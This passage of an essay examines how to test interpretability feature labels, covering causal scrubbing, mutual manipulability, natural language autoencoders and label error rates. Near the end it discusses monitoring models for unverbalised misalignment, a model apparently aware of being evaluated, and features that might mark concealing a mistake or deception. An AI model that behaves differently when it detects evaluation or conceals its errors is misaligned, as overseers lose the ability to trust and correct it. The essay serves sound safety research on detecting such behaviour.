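Two dictionaries trained on the same text can still share a mistake. Šekrst and Geld cite earlier work showing that some methods produce the same explanation even after a network's weights are randomized, so those methods can't be explaining what the network learned. The equivalent control here is to train a dictionary on a randomized copy of the model. If its features get equally convincing labels, then a convincing label alone is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the original model learned.

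### Replacing a feature with its label

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Researchers predict the feature's activation on every token from the text and the label, then run the model with the predictions in place of the real activations. Let $L$ be the model's average loss. The share of the ablation damage that the label repairs is

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{predicted}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

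Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 with the feature ablated, and 2.004 with the activations predicted from the label. The predicted activations recover 60% of the increase in loss caused by ablation. This test is like replacing a function with a version written from its name. The handwritten curve circuit is an example of the same idea applied to a whole group of neurons.

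Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan et al., 2022) turned substitution into a general procedure for testing explanations of a network. A hypothesis about what a network's parts represent implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a part represents only whether a number is above 3, its activation on 5 should work as well as its activation on 8. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network and measures how much worse the network performs.

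Their introductory example is a small network that takes three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D checks whether either answer was yes, and part C doesn't matter. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

- A's activations are interchangeable, because 5 and 8 are both above 3.
- B's are not, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.
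- D's are, because at least one of the first two numbers is above 3 in each input.
- C can take its activation from any input at all.

The procedure starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that matters under the hypothesis, it picks a random input on which that part should have the same value, then repeats the process for the parts that feed into it, with new random inputs. A single run can therefore combine pieces of dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network's answer should stay the same. A score of 100% means the loss is the same as in the intact network, and 0% means it is as high as when the correct answers are shuffled.

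Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether parentheses balance. One explanation covered how two attention heads compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and scored 88%. Another covered how a third head checks the nesting, and scored 84%. The full explanation, which covered both parts in detail, scored 72%. More specific claims permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail.

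The second case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". The simplest account of the attention heads responsible was plausible but scored only 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include some other routes for information.

The same swaps can test a feature label without requiring anyone to predict an exact activation. If the label is "wedding toasts", a retirement toast and a page of tax law both fall outside it, so the test may give the retirement toast the tax page's activation. The model then loses information about the retirement toast, which shows that the label is too narrow. If the label were "weddings", the test could swap activations between a wedding toast and a description of the bride's dress, and the label would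 fail because it is too broad.

This works only if the test texts include retirement toasts. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two concepts that always occur together in the data, because they permit the same swaps. Near misses therefore have to come first. The original method also requires an exact match on the claimed value, which is awkward for continuous values such as the angle of a curve.

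A false hypothesis can also pass when its errors offset each other. Suppose a network uses a rule of thumb and has another part that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. If the test data contains only cases where the rule works, scrubbing away the second part improves the answers, which can hide damage from mistakes elsewhere in the hypothesis. Chan and colleagues suggest letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever this would most change its score.

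Tigges and colleagues carried out something close to the label version in 2026. A language model used a neuron's description to simulate its activation token by token. For strong activations, substituting the simulated values repaired 73% of the ablation damage that a substitution could repair. That seems impressively high for a short description.

The missing 27% is harder to interpret. The simulator may have predicted the right tokens but the wrong activation strengths, which would hardly matter, or the description may have left out a second function that the feature rarely performs. The simulator also has its own knowledge of language, so a vague description might do nearly as well as a precise one. Running it with a rival label would help. If simulating with "weddings" repairs 58% of the damage and simulating with "wedding toasts" repairs 60%, the test has barely distinguished the two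 labels.

The inventors of causal scrubbing had a similar difficulty. One later admitted in a comment to being confused about how to interpret the scores. Buck Shlegeris, another inventor, said one reason the method wasn't more widely used was that "it makes your explanations look bad". Shlegeris expects that nobody will produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than toy models, and would rather judge interpretability methods by how well they do on practical tasks. The result from Tigges and colleagues is some evidence against that pessimism for single neurons, but predicting one neuron's activation is much easier than explaining a whole behaviour.

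### Changing the part and changing the whole

In the philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts that produce a phenomenon and how they interact, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Researchers learn what each part contributes by altering one at a time. But something can affect a phenomenon without being part of its mechanism. Altering a person's blood supply would change their memory, even though the heart isn't considered part of the mechanism of memory.

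Under Carl Craver's influential criterion of mutual manipulability, as *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains, a part belongs to a mechanism if intervening on the part changes what the whole does, and intervening on the whole changes what the part does. The Arabic feature qualifies because ablating it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, and giving the model Arabic text activates the feature.

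The proposed standard needs both of its tests because a feature can pass one and fail the other. A feature that responds to its concept but has no effect when ablated passes only the test from whole to part. The feature in the toy network that raised the output for input 8 under negative steering never activated for that input, so it passes only the test from part to whole.

Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected in 2017 that nobody can intervene on a whole and its part independently, because the whole contains the part. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, responded with a revised criterion, matched interlevel experiments, based on the idea that a working part lies causally between other stages of the process. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that the revision keeps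 the spirit of the original criterion. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* argues that the revision solves the original problem only by reducing the relation between part and whole to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third.

That reduction does no harm for feature labels, because a researcher doesn't manipulate "the model processing Arabic" as a whole. The researcher changes the text, which changes the feature, which may change the output. This suggests testing both links on the same prompts, which is better than running two separate experiments. The researcher would switch the prompt from English to Arabic while holding the feature at its English value, and measure how much of the usual change in output disappears.

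Even so, Craver's criterion is more helpful for deciding whether a feature belongs to a mechanism than for deciding what to call it. The "Donkey Kong transistors" would pass, because disabling one stops the game and starting the game presumably changes what the transistor does. A feature for all toasts would also pass if it were labeled "wedding toasts". So the standard also needs tests where rival labels predict different results.

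### Could the check have refuted the label?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes falsifiability part of the definition of the field. Šekrst and Geld infer from this that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and that the process that produced the explanation must not be able to influence the check.

Their target is the natural language autoencoder, a method Anthropic introduced in 2026. One copy of a language model turns an internal state into a few phrases of English, and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the English. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. In Anthropic's Claude models, the rebuilt states captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

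Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. One lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the other interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list of words to find the right state. If someone replaced the interpretation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new text shifted the rebuilt state. The rebuilding score can't refute this false claim, but an experiment could do so by turning the state up and looking for softer wording.

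Anthropic's own measurements partly support them. Removing a true claim about the text from a description hurt the rebuilding more than removing a false one, so the score partly reflects truth. But removing false claims on related subjects hurt it more than removing false claims on unrelated ones, which suggests that closeness to the right subject matters too. These tests covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing. The method's developers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means.

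Most parts of the proposed standard meet the independence requirement, but if the same language model writes the label, the near misses and the predicted activations, and also grades the steered output, a single misunderstanding can affect every step. The three checks then count as only one, and the 92% falls to 56%. Different people or models should therefore write the label and the tests, and the grader shouldn't know which label is being tested.

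A test can also refute one label without ruling out a close rival. Anthropic's researchers checked descriptions suggesting that Claude knew it was being evaluated. They made prompts more realistic and steered the model towards and away from this awareness, and the measure changed as they expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing the artificial style of the prompts would have produced the same result. Researchers could separate the two by using a badly written prompt from a real user and a polished one from a test. However, they would need to know that the model believed the first was real, and nobody can observe that belief directly.

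### Good enough for what?

Few uses need a label that meets all six conditions. Someone looking through a dictionary for features to investigate can use labels that are often wrong, as long as they know this.

In other cases, researchers can measure usefulness without settling what a feature means. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their activating passages, automated descriptions and outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods. If a neuron catches enough harmful text in testing, a slightly wrong label may not matter. This is close to Shlegeris's advice to judge methods by practical tasks, which seems right for this kind of use.

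It works less well when the label itself is the finding. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards work that could improve safety soon, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If investigators label a feature as concealing a mistake when it actually represents apologetic language, they will report the wrong cause.

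An explanation of that kind may also depend on several labels. If it depends on five labels that each have a 92% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is $0.92^5$, or about 66%.

Šekrst and Geld want a stricter standard when a mistake would have more serious consequences. For exploratory work, they would accept a published error rate and a clear separation between what identifies a state and what the state supposedly does. Before a claim goes into an audit record, they would require it to pass an intervention test. They also suggest using the error rate on claims that researchers can check as a minimum estimate of the error rate on those they can't.

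A feature label has to be most trustworthy when it supports a claim of absence, such as "no deception feature was active, so the model wasn't deceiving anyone". Label precision is little help there, because the claim depends on the feature activating in every case of deception, including kinds that no test contained. It also depends on the dictionary having no second deception feature with another label. Success on known cases can't settle this, because there are no labelled examples of a new kind of deception to test against. Similarly, the function name `check_licence` is good enough for someone tracing how a program starts up, but a security reviewer still has to check whether the function accepts a master key.
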